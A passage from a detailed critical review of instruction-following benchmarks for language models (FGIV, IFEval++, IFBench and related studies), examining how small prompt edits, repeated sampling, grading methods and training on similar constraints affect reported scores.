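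But the InFoBench column reports the constraint-level score that Qin and colleagues defined, while the FGIV column reports the share of prompts passed. If Qwen1.5 7B satisfied each constraint independently 80.58% of the time, it would satisfy all four in 42% of prompts. It actually passed 61.91% of the variants. The same calculation predicts pass rates between 34% and 46% for the six models, and every model did better than its prediction.

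FollowBench and IFEval are closer comparisons because their columns also give prompt-level scores. Every model scored at least 8.8 points lower on both than on the variants. So the variants aren't simply a harder test, and either benchmark would already have shown a developer that these models often missed constraints.

The variants might still expose different failures than the other benchmarks do. Mistral 7B, for instance, came second on the variants and last on FollowBench. But the benchmarks also differ in their topics, types of constraint and grading methods, so the small edits may explain little of the change in ranking.

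### What training on the variants changed

Yang and colleagues trained each model in several ways. They used supervised training on GPT-4's answers, both alone and combined with DPO. As a baseline, they also gave each model supervised training on the seeds without any variants. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

| Training | FGIV variants | InFoBench | FollowBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
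| None | 61.7 | 79.5 | 47.2 | 44.4 |
| Supervised, seeds only | 65.1 | 79.0 | 48.3 | 42.9 |
| Supervised, fresh answers | 67.5 | 79.2 | 48.2 | 44.1 |
| Supervised, revised answers | 66.7 | 78.1 | 48.3 | 45.1 |
| Supervised and DPO, fresh answers | 68.8 | 80.9 | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| Supervised and DPO, revised answers | 69.6 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 |

The last method raised every model's score on the variants. Gains ranged from 5.7 points for Llama 2 7B to 11.8 for Orion 14B. Qwen1.5 14B scored 81.62, the highest of any open model.

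Not all of this improvement came from the variants. Training on the seeds alone raised the average FGIV score by 3.4 points, even though it lowered the IFEval score. The models may have become familiar with this kind of prompt, since the training and test seeds came from the same collection. They may also have learned to write in a way that GPT-4 scores highly, because GPT-4 wrote the answers they trained on and graded their test answers.

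The runs with variants also used more prompts (8,705, versus 1,603 for the seeds alone), so some of the further improvement could come from having more examples. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on 8,705 unrelated prompts, which would have tested this.

IFEval provides better evidence that the training worked, because programs do the grading and its prompts come from elsewhere. Supervised training alone barely changed IFEval scores. Adding DPO to the training on revised answers raised the average to 51.3, which is 6.8 points above the untrained models. The gain on the variants was only slightly larger, at 7.9 points, so the models apparently got better at following constraints in general. But the result also weakens the case that existing benchmarks overlook this skill, since most of the improvement showed up on IFEval.

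Yang and colleagues conclude that revised answers work better than fresh ones for most models, but this is true only when training includes DPO. Revised answers did better for four of the six models with DPO, while fresh answers did better for four of the six with supervised training alone. Many of the differences are tiny. The two DPO runs for Llama 2 7B scored 60.29 and 60.44, a difference of one prompt out of 680. A score near 60% on a test of this size could be off by almost 4 points by chance alone.

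A further experiment, an ablation, removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. It used only Llama 2 7B, which had scored 54.71 before training. These are its scores on the variants after training on revised answers:

| Training | 250 seeds | 500 seeds | 1,000 seeds | 1,603 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 53.97 | 57.06 | 56.62 | 59.26 |
| DPO | 55.29 | 56.76 | 57.65 | 58.68 |
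| Both | 55.29 | 55.74 | 57.50 | 60.44 |

More seeds clearly helped, and 250 were too few to make much difference. The evidence for combining supervised training with DPO is weaker. With all the seeds, the combination beat supervised training alone by eight prompts and DPO alone by 12, but with 500 seeds it did worse than either.

### Recognizing a response to a different prompt

A model might recognize that a response breaks a constraint even if it can't reliably write a response that obeys the constraint. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave models a prompt and a response and asked whether the response met the prompt's instructions. They paired each of the four variants of a seed with GPT-4's responses to all four. The 170 seeds yielded 2,720 pairs. GPT-4 had written the response for the paired prompt in 680 of these, and for a different variant of the same seed in the other 2,040.

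Before training, the six models scored between 53.43 and 71.18. If these figures are plain accuracy, every model did worse than one that always answered "no", which would be right 75% of the time. After supervised training and DPO on revised answers, the scores ranged from 58.04 to 86.76, and four of the six models scored above 75.

This improvement is hard to interpret because three quarters of the correct answers are "no", so a model that merely answered "no" more often would also score higher. Separate scores for the matching and mismatched pairs would show whether the models had learned to tell them apart.

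The mismatches are also larger than they need to be. Suppose the seed asks for a polite SMS, one variant asks for a casual one instead, and another keeps it polite but asks for a longer one. The response to the second variant is polite and longer, so it breaks two of the first variant's constraints. Two mistakes should be easier to notice than one, though Yang and colleagues say that at least two differences make the task harder. Pairing each variant with the response to its seed would have tested whether a model could detect a single difference.

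They also conclude that DPO alone works better for this task than DPO combined with supervised training. In Llama 2 7B, the only model they tested both ways, DPO alone scored higher with revised answers (64.14 vs. 58.04) but slightly lower with fresh ones (55.42 vs. 55.59).

### A cat, a dog and an ambiguous prompt

One example in the paper shows how variants can go wrong. The seed gives the sentence "I have a pet cat" and the search query "dog". The model has to replace one or more words in the sentence to convey the query's meaning, so "I have a pet dog" would be a suitable answer.

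GPT-4 split this seed into four constraints. The first two are to convey the query's meaning and to do so by replacing words. The other two state that the original sentence is "I have a pet cat" and that the query is "dog". These describe the input, and a response can't really satisfy or break them on their own. A test prompt counted as having four constraints may therefore have fewer checkable ones.

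The paper shows three of the variants, with responses from GPT-4 and from Llama 2 7B before and after DPO training on revised answers:

| What the variant asks for | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict the query "dislikes cats" by replacing words | "My pet dog loves cats." (fail) | "I have a pet cat, but I dislike cats" (fail) | "I love my pet cat." (pass) |
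| Convey the query "dog" by adding words, without replacing any | "I have a pet cat. Search Query: dog (new word)" (fail) | "I have a pet cat, and now I have a dog." (pass) | "I have a pet cat and a dog." (pass) |
| Contradict the query "cat" by replacing words | "I have a pet dog." (fail) | "I don't have a pet cat." (fail) | "I have a pet dog." (fail) |

Only the second variant changes just one thing from the seed. In the other two, GPT-4 changed "conveys" to "contradicts" and also changed the query. If a model passes the seed and fails one of those two, a tester can't tell which edit caused the failure.

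The third variant is also ambiguous, and all three models lost credit on it. Contradicting "cat" could mean naming a different animal or denying that there is a cat. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to GPT-4 using one reading when it answered and the other when it graded. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trained Llama model answered using the same reading as the grader and failed too. Perhaps the grader counted "don't" as an added word instead of a replacement.

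Yang and colleagues suggest checking variants for clarity in future. They chose this example to illustrate typical errors, so we can't tell from it how many of the 680 variants have similar faults.

### One verdict for four constraints

The variants differ in small details, but GPT-4 grades each response with a single yes or no, so the verdict doesn't show whether the model missed the constraint that had changed.

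The question is also worded leniently. GPT-4 judges whether the response "attempts to address all the instructions included in the prompt", so a 24-word SMS could arguably pass despite a 20-word limit. GPT-4 also isn't given the list of constraints, although it had already written one for every seed. The judge in Jiang and colleagues' FollowBench is at least given the steps by which each prompt developed.

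Li and colleagues measured how much less accurate a single verdict can be than separate checks of each constraint. They graded one model's responses to 108 IFEval prompts in three ways and compared the results with those of IFEval's own checkers. Separate programs for each constraint gave the right verdict on 93 responses, compared with 74 for one program covering the whole prompt and 75 for an LLM judge giving one overall verdict. The judge passed four of the 27 responses that should have failed and failed 29 of the 81 that should have passed, so single verdicts aren't always too generous.

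A more basic problem is that Yang and colleagues report no scores for the 170 unmodified seeds. Qwen1.5 7B passed 61.91% of the variants, but it might have passed the same share of the seeds. If so, changing a constraint made no difference, and the model was unreliable on prompts of this kind. Gardner and colleagues could draw conclusions about small edits because they had the models' scores on the original items.

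GPT-4's score of 95.00 needs particular caution, because GPT-4 also wrote the variants and graded the responses. If it misinterprets a constraint the same way each time, it will mark its own mistake as correct. Gardner and colleagues recommended that dataset creators write the edits without a model's help, so that the test doesn't reflect one model's quirks. That would have taken a lot of work for the 8,705 training prompts, but they estimated that one person could write roughly 1,000 edited items in about a week, which is more than FGIV's test contains.

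The test seeds weren't used in training, but they come from the same collection as the training seeds, and GPT-4 altered both sets with the same prompt. The improvement on the variants may therefore not carry over to prompts that people write themselves.

### Isolating the changed constraint

A better test would first check that each variant contains exactly one change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a suitable check for a test in which a simulated user gives a wrong detail and later corrects it. An LLM accepts an edit only if it swaps one value for another and leaves the rest of the requirement intact. Replacing "48" with "48 of her closest friends" fails because it adds information. A similar check on the whole prompt should have rejected the first and third cat variants.

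One small edit can also affect the rest of a task. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes a robot test in which replacing "red mug" with the name of another red object may make the description fit two things on the table, or may name something the robot can't grasp. The test's designers therefore fix the requirements first, then have a program choose objects that together satisfy all of them. Written prompts have similar problems. Cutting the SMS limit from 20 words to four would change only one number but leave too little room for a polite request.

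The change should also require a different response. If the limit rises from 20 words to 30, a model can ignore the edit and still pass. The pair "Be polite" and "Be casual" is better, though a few messages could reasonably count as both. A 20-word maximum and a 30-word minimum would be better still, because no message can satisfy both.

The test should also include the seed, which is the original prompt. A later paper, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the original prompt alongside its altered versions and screens those versions for errors. Li and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5 7B passed 71.2% of the original prompts but only between 50.0% and 58.8% of the altered ones, depending on the kind of change. Its constraint-level score fell less, from 78.7% to between 67.9% and 73.2%. These figures don't isolate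 the effect of the edits, because when a constraint such as "reply in English" can't be made stricter, the method adds another constraint, and prompts with more constraints are harder to pass.

The last requirement is to score every constraint and report the changed one separately. Suppose that two models each pass 60% of the variants, and every prompt has four constraints:

| Result | Model that overlooks edits | Model that is unreliable throughout |
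|---|---|---|
| Seeds passed | 100% | 60% |
| Variants passed | 60% | 60% |
| Changed constraint satisfied in the variants | 60% | 88% |
| Each unchanged constraint satisfied in the variants | 100% | 88% |

FGIV's scoring gives these models the same result. The first has the weakness that Yang and colleagues set out to find. The second misses every constraint equally often, changed or not, and would need more general training. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) similarly warns that when a model's reasoning is switched on, its total score can hide worse performance on particular constraints.

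When a model misses the changed constraint, a tester could also check whether the response satisfies the old one. If "Be polite" was changed to "Be casual", a polite reply suggests that the edit had no effect, while a reply that is neither polite nor casual suggests that the model responded to the edit but couldn't produce the right tone. Comparing the seed and variant scores for each type of constraint would show whether the new requirement was harder than the one it replaced.

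This design requires 3,400 verdicts per model, five times FGIV's 680, because it checks four constraints in each of 850 prompts (170 seeds and 680 variants).

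## Do models stay correct when a prompt changes slightly?

Yang and colleagues didn't report scores for FGIV's unmodified seeds, so their results can't show whether the edits made models fail. Dong and colleagues addressed this problem with IFEval++, which groups each IFEval prompt with nine slightly altered versions, called cousin prompts. They measured how often a model passed all ten. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten in 78.4% of the groups.

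A model may fail on slightly altered prompts because it is sensitive to wording, because the altered prompts are harder, or because it fails at random now and then. If the failures are random, ten prompts give it more chances to fail than one. The cause matters to a developer because rewriting a prompt can help a model that is sensitive to wording, while extra attempts are a better remedy for random failures.

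### Changing one number

Dong and colleagues began with a pilot experiment on word counts. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 48 IFEval prompts into templates, so that a program could fill in "at least", "at most" or "around" and a number of words from 50 to 800, in steps of ten. Combining the three phrases, 76 numbers and 48 templates produced 10,944 prompts.

The share of prompts that Qwen3-8B passed varied widely with the number of words requested, especially when the prompt said "around". The larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too. Even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. Any response of up to 600 words satisfies both limits, so the model must have written longer responses when the limit was 610. It may have been reacting to the new number. But if it tends to write about 600 words anyway, any small change could push some responses over the limit.

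### Ten versions of every prompt

For the full benchmark, a language model altered each prompt in three ways. One of the original prompts is for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep.

- Rewording keeps the task and the constraints but expresses them differently, as in "the post should be at least 400 words long".
- An added constraint asks for something extra that shouldn't get in the way, such as a blank line between paragraphs. It acts as a distractor, and the checkers still test only the original constraints.
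- An altered constraint changes what the response must satisfy, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and the checker's settings change to match. Some constraints, such as returning JSON, have nothing to adjust, so the language model changes the task instead.

These edits can go wrong, so GPT-5-mini also screened the new prompts. Its instructions included the code for IFEval's checkers, which let it compare each prompt's constraints with what the code would test. Dong and colleagues designed this screening to err on the side of rejecting prompts, since they could generate replacements.

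The checker caught 898 of the 900 faulty prompts used to refine its instructions, and then 2,997 of 3,000 new ones. A language model had deliberately inserted the errors in all of these prompts. Accidental errors may be harder to spot, so the checker could catch a smaller share of faulty prompts in practice.

The researchers also report a precision of 90.0% on IFEval's 541 original prompts. Precision normally means the share of flagged prompts that are faulty. Here it may mean the share of all prompts that the checker accepted, because the researchers add that many of the flagged prompts were faulty. One flagged prompt required the model to repeat a text containing commas without using any commas. Dong and colleagues list 49 original prompts that they corrected before testing any models.

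The finished benchmark has 541 groups, each with the original prompt and three altered versions of each kind, or 5,410 prompts in all.

### Passing the whole group

The score for one group of k prompts is

reliable@k = I(Σⱼ passⱼ = k)

Here passⱼ is 1 if the response to prompt j satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a group scores 1 only if all k responses pass. The benchmark's score is the average over all groups. With k = 1, the group contains only the original prompt, so reliable@1 is the ordinary prompt-level score.

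A similar measure, pass^k, uses k responses to the same prompt. For the sleep article, reliable@10 requires success on each of ten versions of the request, while pass^10 requires ten successes on one version.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 26 of them open. In the table, each column for a kind of change gives the share of groups in which a model passed the original and all three versions of that kind (all figures in %):

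| Model | Original prompts | Rewording | Added constraint | Altered constraint or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, 18.3%, and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, 61.8%. Rewording caused the smallest drop for most models. The other two kinds of change caused larger drops, and which of them was worse depended on the model.

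But those two kinds of change can also make a prompt harder. Vasileva's results suggest that an extra constraint lowers compliance with the others, even if the checkers don't test the added one. Changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words" rules out an 800-word article that satisfied the original. A model that fails the new version may be bad at hitting a target length rather than sensitive to small edits.

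Some models changed rank between the original prompts and reliable@10. Among the open models, Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th to 7th, which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that reliability is a separate property from accuracy. But the scores behind these ranks are close. Gemma passed 84.3% of the original prompts and 61.6% of the groups, while Qwen3-8B passed 87.6% and 58.8%. On a test with 541 groups, chance could account for differences of about three points.

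### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Adding a prompt to a group can turn a pass into a fail, but never the reverse, so reliable@k can only stay the same or fall as k grows. It would drop even if a model's failures were random and unrelated to wording.

If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten prompts in about 66% of the groups (0.959¹⁰). It actually did so in 78.4%, so its failures cluster in certain groups. If it had passed or failed each group as a whole, the score would have stayed at 95.9%. Some clustering is expected because the prompts in a group usually share a task and a type of constraint. A model that has trouble writing entirely in capitals will probably have trouble with several versions of a prompt that requires it.

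The same arithmetic affects the breakdown by type of constraint. Dong and colleagues name the all-capitals constraint as the hardest, because the average score of six models fell by 41.0 points when they had to pass all ten versions. The starting figures appear to be average pass rates over all ten versions:

| Constraint | Average pass rate | All ten passed | All ten, if failures were independent |
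|---|---|---|---|
| Write only in capitals | 79.7% | 38.7% | 10% |
| Return JSON | 92.5% | 56.8% | 46% |
| Include a title | 99.1% | 96.0% | 91% |

The capitals constraint has the biggest drop, but it also had one of the lowest pass rates to begin with. Its failures cluster far more than they would if they were independent, so the models were comparatively consistent on it but often failed. The JSON result is a better example of unreliability, since the models usually succeeded but often failed at least one version in a group.

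To find out why a score falls, a tester needs some other measurements. Suppose three models each pass 90% of the original prompts and all ten versions in 35% of the groups:

| Cause of the failures | Same prompt passed ten times out of ten | Altered versions passed, on average | All ten versions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 35% | 90% | 35% |
| Sensitivity to small changes | 90% | 90% | 35% |
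| Harder versions | 90% | 35% | 35% |

The model with random failures has a 90% chance of passing on every attempt, so its score drops as much when one prompt is repeated as when the prompt is altered. The sensitive model always gets the same result on the same prompt, but it fails on about one version in ten. The last model is equally consistent and fails because most of the altered prompts are too hard for it. The table uses the simplifying assumption that this model passes or fails all nine altered versions of a prompt together. Reliable@10 is identical for all three models, so it can't be used to tell which problem a model has. Real models will have a mixture of these problems.

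### Sending the same prompt ten times

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of repetition for four models, using ten responses to each original prompt (all figures in %):

| Model | Original prompts, one response | Same prompt, all ten passed | Ten versions, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
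| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

Llama's score fell 21.1 points when it had to pass ten versions of a prompt, and 6.5 points when it had to pass repeated runs of the same prompt. For the three Qwen models, repetition alone produced more than half of the loss. All four models scored lower with altered prompts than with repeated ones, so random variation probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

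Subtracting one test's result from the other is risky because the tests used different settings. For the altered prompts, the models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, so an identical prompt should get an identical response. For the repeated prompts, the models chose each piece at random according to its probability, which adds variation that the other test doesn't have. The main results also don't give a separate average for the altered prompts, so they don't show whether those prompts are harder than the originals.

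Many tests of prompt sensitivity run each prompt only once. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray characters, extra context and paraphrases to general tests such as multiple-choice exams. They found that up to half of the variation in a model's results came from the model answering the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. Because they ran each version only once, they describe this as an upper bound on the effect of the changes. Chance can account for much of such variation. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between a model's responses to the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in fluency (the number of ideas).

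In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) run every prompt 40 times on each model, including prompts with constraints from IFEval and IFBench. This gives an estimated pass rate for each prompt instead of a single pass or fail. If one wording passes 36 times out of 40 and another passes 20 times, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But applying this method to all of IFEval++ would take 216,400 responses per model.

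### Changing only the wording

Zhan and colleagues provide clearer evidence on wording because they kept both the requirement and the checker fixed. Their test has 100 short tasks, each of which requires a response of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They expressed the requirement in several ways and collected three responses to every version. Over 11 models, the share of responses with the right number of words was:

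| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The same responses satisfy every wording, so none is stricter than the others. Random variation can't explain the 20-point gap either, because the first wording scored 49.2% when the researchers ran it again.

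The second row suggests that negative phrasing is only part of the problem. In a follow-up with nine models, "exactly N words" scored 54.9%, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%. The second wording is also positive, but it is longer and puts the number at the end. The "avoid" version scored slightly lower, at 33.8%.

Wording also changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first of the 11 models with "exactly N words" but fifth with "Use no word count except N". Of the pairs of models that could be ranked under both wordings, 24.1% switched order. A benchmark that always uses the same sentence for a constraint therefore partly measures how well each model follows that particular sentence.

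These effects are much larger than those of rewording in IFEval++. Unusual wording is probably one reason, since few people would write "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". Exact counts are also harder than most IFEval constraints, and a model that gets them right only half the time has more room to get worse than one that almost always succeeds.

Ordinary paraphrases tend to have little effect on average scores. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, changed accuracy by no more than 3.2 points for any of 13 model setups. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases usually did less harm than typos, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on its worst paraphrase. A model can still answer inconsistently when its average is stable, because it may gain as many correct answers as it loses.

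Some apparent sensitivity also comes from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and found that scores varied much less between templates when an LLM judge replaced rigid methods, such as matching the expected answer exactly, because the judge accepted correct answers in different words. This problem hardly affects the word-count results, since a nine-word response to a request for eight words is wrong however it is phrased. It could matter more for IFEval++, whose strict scoring can fail a response over formatting such as bold type.

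### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models with both altered and repeated prompts. It has 136 families of easy questions, such as counting objects in a picture or reordering a string of letters, but only 13 families are about obeying constraints. Each family has an original question and three variants that test the same skill. The researchers ran all 544 prompts six times on each of 18 models.

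The main score, family pass^4, estimates the chance of getting four correct responses to each of the four prompts, or 16 in a row. If c of the six responses to a prompt are correct, the chance that four of them chosen at random are all correct is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The family's score is the product of this value for its four prompts. Six correct responses give 1, but five give only 1/3. A model that made one mistake in the 24 responses to a family would therefore score 0.33 for that family.

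The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of this drop also comes from requiring many correct answers in a row. A model with a 97% chance of answering correctly and independent failures would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues had six responses to every prompt, so they could examine why family scores fell. On average, about half of the loss came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half came from prompts that it passed only some of the time. Random variation therefore explains much of the loss, but not all of it. The variants weren't much harder than the originals overall. Among the 12 best models, scores for four correct responses in a row differed by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants.

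A model that failed one prompt in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. When one of these 12 models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on a single prompt. Sensitivity to small changes may not fully explain this, because different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant may be harder than the others for anyone, or only for models. People attempted only the original questions, so the results don't show whether they would have found it harder too.

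The choice of prompts may also contribute to this pattern, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a small test panel had failed it. Some variants also change the correct answer, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The 86% average is weak evidence of how well models obey constraints, because most of the prompts include an image and misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers.

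### Attempts to make models more consistent

Among several remedies, Dong and colleagues tried predicting which prompts a model would fail, so that a developer could choose a safer wording. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on two Qwen models' stated confidence scored 0.55 and 0.52. A simple classifier based on the models' internal activity at the end of the prompt scored about 0.76 for both, which is useful but far from dependable.

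Telling a model that it was highly skilled at following instructions didn't help, and some personas in the system prompt made models less reliable. More reasoning usually improved reliable@10, particularly for GPT-5-mini, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's score.

The most effective remedy was to generate several responses to each prompt and keep one that passed. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B beat the 71.0% that Llama 3.3 70B achieved with one. Gains leveled off at about 12 responses. But the test counted a prompt as passed if any of its responses satisfied the benchmark's own checkers, so it assumed error-free selection. A developer would first have to extract the constraints from each user's prompt and write checks for them, and mistakes at either step would reduce the benefit.

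Training helped only when the examples resembled the test. Qwen2.5-7B became slightly less reliable after training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Supervised training on 6,623 cousin prompts, with passing responses from Llama 3.3 70B, raised its reliable@10 from 34.8% to more than 45%. DPO on the same prompts worked less well.

However, those training prompts were altered versions of the same IFEval prompts used in the test, and Dong and colleagues removed only exact duplicates of the test prompts. A model could therefore have practiced writing the sleep article with at least 410 words before being tested on a version that required around 450. The gain may come from familiarity with these particular tasks and constraints, so a fair test of the training would need prompts that differ in both.

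## Do high scores carry over to constraints a model has not been trained on?

Whether a high score is evidence that a model can follow unfamiliar constraints depends on what researchers keep out of training. A test prompt can differ from the training prompts in only one way, as in Dong and colleagues' training experiment with cousin prompts.

### What a tester can hold out

Suppose a model has trained on many prompts that say "Use at most 20 words". A tester could hold out any of these:

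| Held out | Example of a test | What a pass shows | What training may still have supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A new request with "Use at most 20 words" | The model can apply a familiar constraint to a new task | The constraint, word for word |
| The wording | "Keep it to 20 words or fewer" | It recognizes the constraint in other words | Practice at writing 20 words |
| The value | "Use at most 35 words" | It can keep to other limits | The wording and the habit of stopping in time |
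| The type | "Put an emoji at the end of every sentence" | It can obey a constraint it hasn't practiced | Similar types, such as ending every sentence with a given word |
| The rules of a policy | A company handbook with a changed spending limit | It follows the document it has been given | An earlier version of the handbook, and common business practice |

FGIV holds out only prompts. Holding out constraint types is a stricter test, but how strict depends on how the researchers define the types. Most lists count "at most 20 words" and "at most three sentences" as different types, yet both require the model to stop before exceeding a limit.

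### IFBench and its 58 new types

Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in July 2025 to test models on types of constraint that developers hadn't trained them on. It has 58 types that aren't among the 25 in IFEval. The researchers asked users of language models which constraints they had tried, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept those that a short program could check. One type requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. Others require at least a given number of people's names, a French word in every Nth position, or three sentences with the same number of characters but no words in common.

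The requests are also new. Most of the 300 prompts combine one or two constraints with a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers used WildChat requests that had never been released publicly, so developers couldn't have trained on them by downloading the collection. Annotators then checked that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. Eleven of the 58 constraint types are complete requests, such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order.

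By then, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%, though OpenAI's o3 scored higher. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular constraints instead of a general skill. They point out that the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes training prompts that combine synthetic instructions with IFEval's own constraint types.

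### How far has the gap closed?

The best models now score about as well on IFBench as leading models did on IFEval in mid-2025. In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The top score had barely changed since May, when Grok 4.20 already scored 82.9%.

Other strong models score much lower. Ai2 (2026), the institute that publishes IFBench, reported in May that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of general ability at the time. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that scores cluster by model family because developers concentrate on training for coding and tool use, which rarely improves constraint-following.

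LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval, while its *IFBench* page gives the same model 76.5%. That is still a gap of 18.5 points, compared with 43 points for the older and smaller Qwen2.5 7B in Pyatkin and colleagues' results. The site's figures may be unreliable, though, because its IFBench leader is Hermes 3 70B, a 2024 model, with 81.2%. That score is hard to believe when much stronger models from 2025 scored below 50%.

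Higher scores also don't prove that models have become better at constraints they haven't been trained on. IFBench's list of constraints and its checkers have been public since 2025, so a developer could write thousands of training prompts with the same 58 types of constraint. Even developers who avoid this may gradually adapt their methods to the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a widely used benchmark, which over time has much the same effect as contamination, the leaking of test material into training.

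ComplexIF shares 54 constraint types with IFBench, so it gives some idea of how well IFBench scores carry over. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on IFBench but passed fewer than half of ComplexIF's tasks with two constraints. Those tasks are harder in other ways, since ComplexIF spreads the constraints over several messages and uses a different mix of types. Still, a user relying on the IFBench score would have expected much better results.

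### What training on other constraints teaches

Pyatkin and colleagues also ran controlled training experiments, in which they knew exactly which constraints a model had practiced. IFTrain, their set of training constraints, has 29 further types. They attached constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to requests from a public dataset, used a list of known conflicts to avoid impossible combinations, and trained models with reinforcement learning on the checkers' verdicts. The scores of three models that already had instruction tuning were:

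| Model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | IFBench, before | IFBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

All three models gained at least as many points on IFBench as on IFEval, even though they had been trained on IFEval's constraint types and not IFBench's. So training on some types does help with others. However, IFEval scores had less room to rise. Training removed 59% of the Tülu model's failures on IFEval but only 26% of those on IFBench.

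Some of the gain on IFBench may come from types that were new in name only. One constraint, which requires a given keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence, is in both the test list and the training list. Several others are close relatives:

- IFTrain has "include a palindrome", and IFBench has "include at least 10 palindromes".
- IFTrain forbids repeating any word, while IFBench forbids repeating any word more than a given number of times.
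- IFTrain bans neighboring words that start with consecutive letters of the alphabet. IFBench bans neighboring words that start with the same letter.

IFBench classifies all four of these as constraints on words, the category where the Tülu model improved most, from 7.0% to 48.1%. Its score on counting constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. The researchers don't report separate scores for the types with no close match in training, which would show how much of the improvement reflects a general skill.

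The other experiments varied one feature of the training data at a time.

IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two, but models trained on prompts with up to five or six did better on both benchmarks than models trained on prompts with fewer. Training on combinations therefore seems to teach models something beyond how to follow each constraint on its own.

**Familiar and unfamiliar types.** The researchers trained on all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's constraint types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they added. Training on a type helped mainly with that type, as one would expect if high IFEval scores partly reflect training on IFEval's constraints.

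Models trained on constraint values from a separate range did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. For a limit on the number of sentences, for example, one training set used values from 20 to 40, while the test used values from 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as using the same range, and often better. This suggests that a model's skill at a constraint depends partly on the values it was trained on. But high limits may also teach a model little about stopping early, because a model that rarely writes more than 20 sentences already satisfies "at most 30 sentences."

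Leaving all constraints on length or on keywords out of training lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out those on capital letters or on format barely changed it, and the model still reached 89.65%. The model may have hardly needed to learn about format, which is a simpler explanation than that it learned about format from the other categories. Before this training, it already satisfied 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of those on capitals, but only 68.6% of those on length.

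### Reinforcement learning and preference optimization

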